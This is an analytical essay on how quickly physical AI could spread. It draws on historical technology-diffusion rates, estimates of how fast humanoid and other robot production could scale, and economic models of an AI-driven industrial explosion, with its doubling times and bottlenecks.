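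Suppose a country needs 1,000 megawatts of new capacity. It could build one plant in eight years, or install 100,000 small generators that each take a day to fit. If the plant has a design fault, the engineers may find out only in the eighth year. With the small generators, the factory can correct a fault after the first few hundred, while those already installed produce electricity. A buyer can also try one small unit without risking much.

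Part of the advantage of small units may come from existing networks rather than from size. Small units often replace a device that plugs into a network already in place, as a new light bulb does, while large ones are more likely to need a network of their own. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of size. In IIASA's *Smaller scale solutions needed for rapid progress towards emissions targets*, a summary of the research, co-author Nuno Bento says that small-scale innovations "are not a panacea". Solar panels and heat pumps still need electricity networks, and electric cars still need charging stations.

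China built its high-speed railways quickly, even though railway lines are among the largest and most site-specific kinds of infrastructure. France did the same with nuclear power, one of Sovacool's fast cases. In both countries, the government ordered many similar projects in a row, so builders could apply what they had learned to the next one. This may give large projects some of the advantages of mass production, but few governments have kept up such a programme for long.

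AI needs both small, factory-made equipment, such as chips, batteries and robots, and large infrastructure built on site, such as transmission lines, substations and the chip factories themselves. The market for on-site generators already somewhat fits the pattern that Wilson and colleagues describe. INNIO, which makes piston engines, plans to expand much faster than Siemens Energy, which makes far larger gas turbines.

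If that pattern holds, the supply of robots could grow much faster than the grids that power their factories. Robots would then spread first where there is already enough power.

### How far the record applies to AI

Any list like this over-represents famous successes. The sociologist Everett Rogers, who wrote the standard book on how innovations spread, warned that researchers mostly study innovations that succeeded. Sovacool's list includes Indonesia's switch to cooking gas, but India tried many times to change how households cook without any comparable result. Grübler gives an example from the nineteenth century, when American inventors patented more than a thousand devices to catch the sparks from locomotive chimneys. None solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam.

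A list of successes can't show how likely a technology is to spread at all. It may also make change look too quick, because it seldom includes programmes that stalled after ten years. Studies of whole energy systems avoid some of this bias, since their totals include the failures and the places that never switched. This is one reason they report longer transitions.

Grübler's 265 cases also amount to fewer than 265 independent cases, because all come from the United States and many belonged to the same wave of growth. Railways needed steel, steelmakers needed coal, and railways carried the coal, so a delay in one probably delayed the others.

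With those cautions, the record gives a starting point for estimating how quickly different kinds of physical AI could spread. A machine that fits into an existing network and saves its owner a lot of money could plausibly have a 10–90% time of 10 to 20 years, as cars and diesel locomotives did. A driverless truck that works on ordinary roads would be a good candidate. A machine that helps only some users, or forces firms to change many other things, might take 30 to 40 years, like the tractor and the dial telephone. A new network has usually taken around 50 years. These figures leave out the time before a technology reaches 10%, which can add a decade or more.

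The historical durations also come from a time when people did all the building. Human engineers designed the locomotives, human workers laid the track, and the number of trained people limited how much any country could build at once. AI that could do this work would remove a limit that applied in every past case, so the durations are much weaker evidence about an economy with such AI than about one without it.

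However, farmers kept their horses and AT&T kept its village operators mainly because the new machines did not yet save enough money. Faster construction would have shortened these delays only by making the machines cheaper.

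## How fast robots could be manufactured

Suppose software that could do most manual jobs arrived tomorrow, and it saved so much money that nearly every employer wanted robots to run it. How long it took to spread would then depend on how fast factories could make the robots.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) tried to estimate how quickly robot manufacturing could grow. They assume that money is not a constraint and that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the factories. They mostly leave out robots that help build robots, and any superintelligent AI that might direct the work. They therefore test premise 2 for robots while assuming premise 4.

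### Production in 2025 and 2026

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière give this projection little weight, since going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work, so these sales are a poor guide to what employers would do. The quadruped trend is more reliable, since customers use these robots for inspection and security. Chinese makers have cut quadruped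 prices to as little as $1,600, over 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics.

Humanoid production has kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half and expects more than 50,000 for the year, about three times the 2025 total, which implies a doubling time of roughly seven months. Makers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter (IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026), about as many as in the whole of 2025. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 shipments in the first half but forecast 60,000 for the year (WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026).

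Few of these robots do manual work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots combined. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, but its commercial category may include robots that greet visitors or perform. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, while factories and warehouses were still running trials.

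Forecasters who don't assume a sudden jump in demand expect growth to slow. Both Smart Analytics Global and IDC (2026) forecast about half a million humanoids a year by 2030. To reach that from 50,000 a year, production would have to double about every 14 months.

### Sudden demand in the past

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see what a jump in demand might do to output. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after the shock. The last column divides the "after" figure by the "before" figure.

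| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

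Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they consider most comparable. This leaves out the highest figure, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones. Leaving out rubber is partly justified, because an industry that starts from almost nothing can easily multiply its output. Even so, the United States needed four years to build that industry, with the government paying. Drone makers, by contrast, could start in small workshops without purpose-built factories, and output of the small drones that pilots steer through an onboard camera passed 2 million a year.

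The acceleration multiplies the yearly growth factor. It does not divide the doubling time. If output grows by a factor *g* each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, so its annual growth factor, *g*, is 2.3. Multiplying *g* by 1.4 gives 3.2, or a doubling every seven months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1, or a doubling every five months. Denain and Rivière give a range of five to eight months. They give 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots, but the same formula gives 8 to 20 months.

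For humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when makers are producing about 200,000 a year and doubling output every nine months. The shock would raise annual growth in output from a factor of 2.5 to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years at those rates, makers would be producing between 9 and 34 million a year, which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million.

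Nobody could order a car company to make robots the way wartime governments could order one to make tanks. The comparison is also no guide to which part or machine would run out first, so Denain and Rivière then looked at factories and components.

### Building the factories

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting a car plant is faster, at 6 to 10 months, and Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric cars in 8 to 10.

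These are times to first production, and full production can take much longer. Tesla stopped building its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, in the spring of 2026 and cleared the old line in 46 days to make room for its humanoid robot, Optimus, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla had begun early production by October, which fits the 6 to 10 months. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, expects the line to need at least another year to reach its planned rate of about 20,000 robots a week. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that outside customers will have to wait until around the end of 2027.

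In an earlier investor call transcribed by AllMind, Musk said that Optimus would be Tesla's hardest product to scale up because every part is new. A maker of electric cars can at least buy wheels from existing suppliers. Tesla still has to sort out about 10,000 components and production details and faces limits on supplies of rare-earth magnets from China, according to the Russian-language report *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Some of this delay comes from an unfinished design, though, so a company copying a proven robot should reach full production sooner.

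Floor space and staff look less difficult. RoboFab, a humanoid factory owned by the American company Agility, has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it can make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that building the plants would take 40,000 construction workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people.

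The staffing estimate is probably too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and scaling that by floor space gives nearly 800,000. Large plants should need fewer people per robot, but RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so even its planned output per square foot is mostly unproven. Still, 800,000 workers would be manageable for a worldwide industry with almost unlimited demand.

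### The shortage of reducers

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of those. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that turn the motor's fast, weak spin into slower motion with enough force to lift a leg. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them.

Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one fairly simple humanoid:

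| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints such as thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, for joints such as elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for tight spaces such as wrists | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The real limits on robot production are lower than the table suggests, because the parts also go into other machines. For example, factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six each or 750,000 quadrupeds, but not both.

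A limit of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times production in 2025 but only ten times the 2026 forecast. If output keeps doubling every seven months, humanoid makers would need all the world's planetary reducers in about two years.

Reducer makers can expand too. Their parts need to be accurate to within micrometres, rather than the nanometres of a computer chip, and can be made without clean rooms. Chinese makers accept lower profit margins and work close to the robot companies they supply. Denain and Rivière think that output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and that a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Spread over three years, that rise would multiply output by 2.2 to 3.1 each year. American tank and rubber makers grew faster than that during the war, and TSMC's chip packaging grew about 2.2-fold a year in 2024 and 2025.

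### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the two limits for a shock at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full-speed growth. The figures are yearly rates of production at the end of 2030.

| Yearly output | How likely | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million humanoids | Clearly achievable | Reducer makers roughly follow their current plans |
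| 5–10 million humanoids | Plausible | Reducer output grows much faster, and several waves of factories open on time |
| Over 15 million humanoids | Only if things go unusually well | Even more reducers, and probably simple hands |
| 2–5 million quadrupeds | Clearly achievable | Fewer small reducers than humanoids |
| 8–15 million quadrupeds | Central estimate | Large growth in reducer output |
| 100–200 million drones | Achievable | No especially scarce part |
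| 1 billion drones | Hard | A very large expansion in propeller output |

The range for humanoids is lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison. The lower range seems more believable because it allows for the time before the first new factories open.

### How much work could the robots do?

Ten million robots a year sounds like a lot, but Denain and Rivière note that billions of people do physical work. Take 2 billion as a cautious figure. If output grew at a steady rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to *R* million a year at the end of 2030, the total built in those three years, in millions, would be

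total = 3 × (*R* − 0.2) / ln(*R*/0.2)

With *R* = 10, that is 3 × 9.8/3.9, or about 7.5 million robots. For 2 billion manual workers, this is about one robot per 270 workers.

Robots don't need to sleep, so the table also shows the result if each one works 120 hours a week, three times as long as a person, at the same speed.

| Yearly output at end of 2030 | Robots built, 2028–2030 | Share of manual workers | Share of work at three shifts |
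|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3.1 million | 0.16% | 0.5% |
| 10 million | 7.5 million | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 30 million | 18 million | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Even at the highest figure from the wartime comparison, robots would therefore do less than 3% of the world's manual work three years after the shock. They would have a much larger effect if they all went to one country. About 100 million people in the United States have jobs that they can't do entirely from home, and 7.5 million robots working three shifts could do the work of more than a fifth of those people.

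The growth rate of robot production after 2030 matters more than the starting level. About 330 million robots working three shifts could do half the world's manual work. If makers were producing 10 million a year at the end of 2030, they would reach that total in under five years if output doubled every year, and in about seven if it doubled every two years. Robots could therefore do half of manual work roughly 8 to 10 years after the shock, before allowing for robots that wear out. Manufacturing time could plausibly delay physical AI by about a decade, but a delay of several decades would require much slower growth than the wartime record suggests.

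### Putting the machines to work

Self-driving taxis are a useful comparison because companies already know how to mass-produce cars. Alphabet's Waymo has about 4,000 in 15 American cities and reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports production of about 452,000 vehicles in three months, or about 20,000 every four days. Waymo also has to fit its cars with sensors and computers, but a shortage of cars can't explain why its fleet is so small.

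Besides cars, each new city needs depot staff to charge and maintain them and remote operators to help those that get stuck (UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, 2026). Tesla's preparations for a new city include testing, permits and training for fire and ambulance crews. In October 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that launch dates in most new cities would depend on local regulators, and that Washington, D.C., would need more groundwork than others (Observer's *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What’s Next*, 2025).

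Approval can be quick. The Chinese technology company Baidu got a permit to test cars without a safety driver in Dubai in January 2026 and began selling rides there in March (Baidu, 2026). It opened an operations centre in the city in January, according to Zawya's *Baidu and Uber partner to bring Apollo Go autonomous ride-hailing to Dubai*. By contrast, Waymo announced plans to test in Tokyo in 2024, and paid rides there were still only planned in October 2026.

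Fleets also start small in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg count of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio. The three largest fleets make up about two-thirds of Waymo's cars.

Goldman Sachs expects the world's commercial robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to 1 million in 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). Operators would have to double their fleets every eight or nine months for five years to reach that number. Robotaxis can spread before private cars wear out, but operators still have to launch service city by city.

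Robots may be easier to deploy in factories than across cities, at least after the first installation. The Chinese company AgiBot took about four months to get its first robot workstation running in a factory, but only one to two weeks for each later copy, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Those workstations were nearly identical, though, while a robot rewiring old houses would find a different layout in each one.

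### What could change the estimates

Complex hands could limit how many robots can be made. Denain and Rivière's humanoid has simple hands, but they estimate that Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators (the motors that move the fingers) per hand. If most manufacturers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers, so a supply sufficient for 10 million robots would be enough for only about 3.3 million. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing factories may not be able to make enough of them. AgiBot's hand-making spin-off, one of the market leaders, had produced just over 15,000 hands by autumn 2026, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). That is enough for about 7,500 two-handed robots.

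Many warehouse jobs don't need fingers, and better software can partly make up for simple hardware. For example, robots from the company Physical Intelligence have done precise tasks with plain grippers. A shortage of good robotic hands would probably delay the use of robots in repair and construction more than in warehouses.

Demand could also be much larger than in any of the wartime cases. A robot that did a worker's job for a fraction of the cost would be worth buying in almost every country, and companies would have good reason to spend heavily on whichever part was scarce. Falling prices would increase demand further. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, started from a price of about $100,000 at 10,000 robots a year and assumed that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of output. Ten doublings, to about 10 million a year, would cut the cost to $11,000. But Todd reports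 that the rate has ranged from 5 to 40% in other industries, and at 5% the robot would still cost $60,000.

A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a forum version of Todd's post, expects production to reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligent AI. The commenter argues that well-run companies already get past bottlenecks that hold up their rivals, citing SpaceX, which moves perhaps five times as fast as Blue Origin. A fivefold advantage over a slow competitor is weak evidence that any company could expand robot production that quickly. Reaching a billion a year from the 2026 level in that time would require doubling output every three to four weeks. With today's designs, it would also require 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes.

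Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to help build robots. Denain and Rivière agree that this would shorten their timelines, but only after the first few waves of production, because people would have to build the early robots.

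## Whether AI could speed up the building itself

Premise 4 is that AI will not shorten replacement and construction times enough to matter. The boldest challenge is the idea of an industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories that make more robots. Physical output could then double in about a year, rather than the few decades it takes now.

### People first, then robots, then tiny machines

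Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs it. A bricklayer might wear a phone so that an AI could watch and listen, catch mistakes and suggest quicker methods. This stage would probably come first because it needs only better AI, while the later stages need new machines.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing workers. They multiply three gains: workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over office jobs. They base the first figure on the best workers in a firm, who produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the second on top firms, which are about three times as productive as the average firm.

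Tenfold looks too high, because top firms presumably owe part of their lead to having better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of it twice. In the American manufacturing data that Binder uses, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets only about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post doubts that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide and many office workers might prefer living on benefits. Builders who work twice as fast also need materials twice as fast, so the supply of materials could limit the gains.

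In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The machines together must be able to make everything needed to build more of them, but no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of physical capital, so their capital takes about two years to produce its own value. Running factories day and night and managing them better could shorten this to a year or less.

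The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. If a robot works three times as many hours as a labourer paid $40,000 a year and is twice as productive per hour, it does $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this estimate to between one and two years, mainly because new factories cost more to build in a hurry. They then lower it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

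The number of robots would grow faster as they became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, based on how costs have fallen in other industries.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of products. Small things are quicker to build, and small animals multiply quickly. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take doubling times of days or weeks as the limit for machines too, though one commenter saw no reason why evolution should have found the fastest possible speed. An engineer commenting on Binder's work applied the link between size and speed to ordinary machinery and estimated that a machine shop shrunk to a fifth of its normal size could double in about five weeks. Nobody yet knows how to make tiny machines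 that could produce everything a modern economy needs, so this stage is too speculative to put a date on.

### What an economy needs to copy itself

Another commenter complained that Davidson and Hadshar neglected the energy and raw materials that robot factories need. Binder's calculations include both. They start from input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The tables might list, for example, the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium.

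The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the 2017 tables, which cover about 400 industries, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry uses and how fast they wear out. Binder assumes that robots and computers do all the work and that all output goes into expanding production.

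An economy with two industries shows how a growth rate follows from this. Suppose a machine in a machine factory can turn two tonnes of steel into one new machine a year, and a machine in a steelworks can make two tonnes of steel a year. Each new machine then takes a year's work from two existing machines, one in each industry. If half the machines are in each industry, the stock can grow at a rate of 0.5 a year. With any other split, either steel or factory time runs short.

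For hundreds of industries, the condition is

x = Mx + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every industry's output. Mx is the output that industries use up in making other goods, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and Bx is the capital stock needed to produce x. If every industry grows at the rate g, the economy has to add gBx of new capital each year. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest g an economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it.

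At a growth rate of g, output doubles every 0.69/g years. The table gives the doubling times, in months, implied by the growth rates in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Factories keep current hours | Factories run day and night, with normal stoppages | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
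| The cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays of six months for buildings and one for equipment | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consuming part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects automated factories to fall somewhere between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of 9 to 14 months before consumption.

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast factories could double because the robots would pay for themselves quickly. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does about $260,000 worth of work a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time for factories running day and night would rise from 11 to 18 months.

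In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction nearly 20%, compared with 5%. Robots would account for only 1.4%.

Metals would hardly slow growth, since mining is a small part of the economy and manufacturers can often substitute one metal for another. Oil is a bigger problem. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times the size of today's would largely exhaust the world's oil. If the economy ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected in 2030, it would double in 18 months instead of 11, before counting delays and consumption. One commenter pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed, so doubling on solar power would probably take more than 18 months.

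### Why the first doubling is the slowest

These doubling times assume an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools. Binder therefore also modelled the transition from the present American economy, calculating the path of investment that reaches that mix as soon as possible without letting anyone's consumption fall.

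Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because those industries are small compared with what rapid growth would need. Energy would be the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare output to redirect towards it, and because power plants need a lot of capital for what they produce. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses energy as a rough measure of the size of the whole economy.

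If half of output is reinvested and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles after 4.3 years. It doubles again only 2.3 years later, because by then the economy has many more factories that make machinery and building materials. With 30% reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range.

Scrapping existing buildings for their materials would help little. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in shops, offices and houses that a fast-growing economy would not need to expand. But Binder found that reusing their materials would bring the doubling of energy output forward by at most a few months, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share. Most of these buildings are still in use, and materials from a house are not very useful for building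 a factory.

Four to five years is probably an optimistic forecast. In Binder's model, a single planner makes every investment in the best possible order, which thousands of competing investors would not do. The period is also counted only from when AI can do all the work. Binder notes that the transition could be quicker if the economy has already shifted towards robots and capital goods by then.

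### How much construction delays slow growth

Binder uses a simpler economy, with only one industry, to show the effect of delay. Without any delay, it would grow at the rate *A*. If new capital takes *T* years to come into use, the factories that open today come from the output of *T* years ago, when the economy was smaller. At a growth rate of *g*, it was e^(−*gT*) times its present size, so

*g* = *A*·e^(−*gT*)

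The growth rate appears on both sides because a delay lowers growth more when the economy is growing faster. The simplest way to solve the equation is to try values of *g* until the two sides match. When *A* is 0.8 and *T* is 2, a *g* of 0.38 fits, because the economy would have been 47% of its present size two years ago, and 47% of 0.8 is about 0.38.

| Delay (*T*) | Growth rate per year (*g*) | Doubling time (years) |
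|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| 7 years | 0.20 | 3.5 |

A new high-voltage line takes at least about seven years to build. Even if every factory, robot and power plant took that long, a fully automated economy would double in size every three and a half years, or about every five if people consumed half its output. Long build times alone therefore can't keep such an economy's growth close to today's rate. They would delay the faster growth, though, because the first new factories would take seven years to open.

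When delays are long, shortening them can raise growth more than making factories more productive. With a five-year delay, doubling factory productivity, *A*, to 1.6 raises growth from 0.24 to 0.32 a year, while halving the delay raises it to 0.34.

Delays slow growth less in Binder's full model because the longest ones apply to buildings, which make up only about half of the capital. Builders also add materials gradually, so a four-year project ties up the average brick or beam for about two years. If equipment takes about five weeks to come into use, lengthening the average delay for buildings from three months to two years would raise the doubling time from 12 months to 17.

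### Why fast growth favours cheap, short-lived equipment

In an economy that doubled every year, a machine built to last 30 years would be a waste. The economy would grow about a billionfold in that time, so the machine's output would hardly matter in its later years. It would be better to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner and use the savings to build more of them now.

The yearly charge used earlier for early retirement shows the effect. Suppose a firm can choose between a $300,000 machine that lasts 30 years and a $200,000 machine that lasts five. At 5% interest, the long-lived machine costs about $20,000 a year and the short-lived one about $46,000. But if investors can double their money every year, the interest rate is in effect 100%. The long-lived machine then costs $300,000 a year and the short-lived one about $206,000.

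High returns on new machines would also give owners less reason to scrap old ones. In the earlier example, an old machine cost $100,000 a year to run and a new one cost $300,000 to buy. At 100% interest, the yearly charge for the new machine would be about $300,000, so replacing the old one would lose money even if the new one cost nothing to run. Owners would keep their old machines and add new ones, which would soon far outnumber the old.

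The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this idea to solar power. An economy that runs on solar panels can grow only as fast as the panels can generate the energy it took to make them, a limit that a commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post had also raised. Today's panels take about a year to generate that much energy. Most of their mass helps them survive decades outdoors, so Binder designed panels, wiring and storage to last one year instead of 25. The whole system, including 1,000 km of transmission, would generate the energy it took to make it in about ten days.

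After adding supply chain delays and the energy needed to build the factories, Binder finds that such a system could double in about 16 days. This limit accounts only for energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips might be slower. The design also relies on perovskite tandem cells, a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make at large scale.

Other changes in production methods could speed up growth using existing technology. Automated factories would need no offices, and their vehicles would need no drivers' cabs. Binder also considers going back to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 used many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. Binder estimates that all these changes together could reduce the doubling time to four to eight months.

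The savings from short-lived equipment are among the least certain. Binder's limits on how far designers could cut each type of capital come from estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that are not based on measurements.

### Does everything have to be automated?

All of these results depend on AI being able to do physical work. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, but automating research alone might not. An AI that excelled at computer work but couldn't run a factory might therefore not have that effect.

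Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs like mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, which is a good reason to think that control, rather than the machines themselves, has been the main obstacle. Robots still need much improvement, though, since few of the humanoids sold in 2026 do manual work.

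Binder thinks the remaining tasks would matter less than people expect if AI could do almost everything. Suppose people still had to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. Binder expects that AI could do the last task too by then.

The 20-fold figure assumes that everybody is able and willing to do the remaining task. If that task were wiring high-voltage equipment and only a quarter of workers could learn it, production could grow only fivefold, which would still be an enormous change. But if people had to do half of all tasks, production could at most double, and there would be no explosion. The argument therefore depends on AI being able to do nearly all the work in mining, manufacturing, construction and energy, but not jobs such as babysitting or singing.

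### Permits and queues

For the fastest construction times, Binder leaves out permits and assumes that every project matches the quickest known example, with robots working day and night. If permits only added time, the delay formula suggests that growth would slow but still be very fast.

A regulator can also refuse permits or limit their number, which the formula doesn't cover. If officials approved only enough new power plants each year to add 5% of today's capacity, doubling capacity would take 20 years, however fast robots could build the plants. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assesses the arguments for and against a tenfold acceleration in growth, and includes regulation and production bottlenecks among those against.

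Binder replies that such limits would be hard to maintain because some government would eventually allow what others had banned. If one American state banned automated factories, companies could build them in the next, and a country that refused them would fall behind its rivals. This argument is plausible over several decades but less convincing over ten years. Governments have put up with slow permitting for power lines even though the delays are expensive, and a company that moves abroad still has to find electricity, suppliers and a port.

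Binder's build times also exclude queues. A large transformer takes about three months to make, and Binder uses that figure instead of the two to four years buyers now wait. This is reasonable for an economy in steady growth, where transformer makers expand as fast as their customers, but less so for the first few years, when demand could grow much faster than supply.

The transition model does limit each industry to what its existing factories can produce, so it captures some shortages. But it divides the economy into only 71 industries. A shortage of the special steel for transformer cores would be hidden in the average for all metals, and a planner in the model could get around it by making more ordinary steel. Real shortages often involve a single part made by a handful of suppliers, such as the reducers in robot joints. Binder's estimate of four to five years could therefore be too short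 even if the totals for metals and machinery are right.

### Are chips hidden in the averages?

A commenter on Binder's series suggested that the most advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because chip factories are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips would be a small part of the capital stock even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by investing more. The commenter replied that it was unclear whether more investment could achieve such a large expansion in time, and that chips might become the bottleneck only after several doublings.

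Binder acknowledged not having studied chips in detail and said the model might miss a shortage within a larger industry. The amount of computing needed to replace each worker is also very uncertain. Binder's central estimate is about $3,300 of data-centre equipment per worker, but it rests on an estimate of human brain performance whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. At 100 times the central estimate, the equipment would cost $330,000 per worker, or 11 times as much as the robot body. Binder's high-cost case reaches only ten times the central estimate, though Binder expects that even a thousandfold higher cost would not hold back growth for long, because computing for a given task keeps getting cheaper.

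### Who would buy it all?

People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. According to Binder, an automated economy would double about every 20 months if people consumed half of its output, and competition would probably keep reinvestment high. If two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would produce twice as much after two years.

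Some countries might choose to consume their wealth rather than reinvest it. But in Binder's transition model, energy output still doubles within seven years when only 30% of output is reinvested, so low savings would be more likely to slow the explosion than prevent it.

A more basic objection is that there may not be enough demand. One commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that a growing industry buys its own products, as when a steelworks buys machines from a factory that buys its steel. They added that governments might spend without limit on an arms race. The first answer explains how growth could continue, but not why anybody would want it to once it no longer benefited people.

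Binder has a better answer for the first few doublings. Bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But that need creates demand only if people can pay. If workers lost their wages and a few owners received most of the income, demand for houses and cars could fall far short of the need for them.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writes that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because a maximum growth rate describes only how fast an automated economy could grow if people chose to expand it as fast as they could. The analyses are still strong evidence against one version of premise 4, in which factories and power plants physically need decades to multiply.

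### What AI could do before full automation

AI could shorten construction projects without replacing every worker. Much of the work that comes before construction is done on computers, including simulating how a new user would affect the grid, drawing up designs and preparing permit applications. AI agents can already finish day-long software tasks, so they should be able to help with much of this work.

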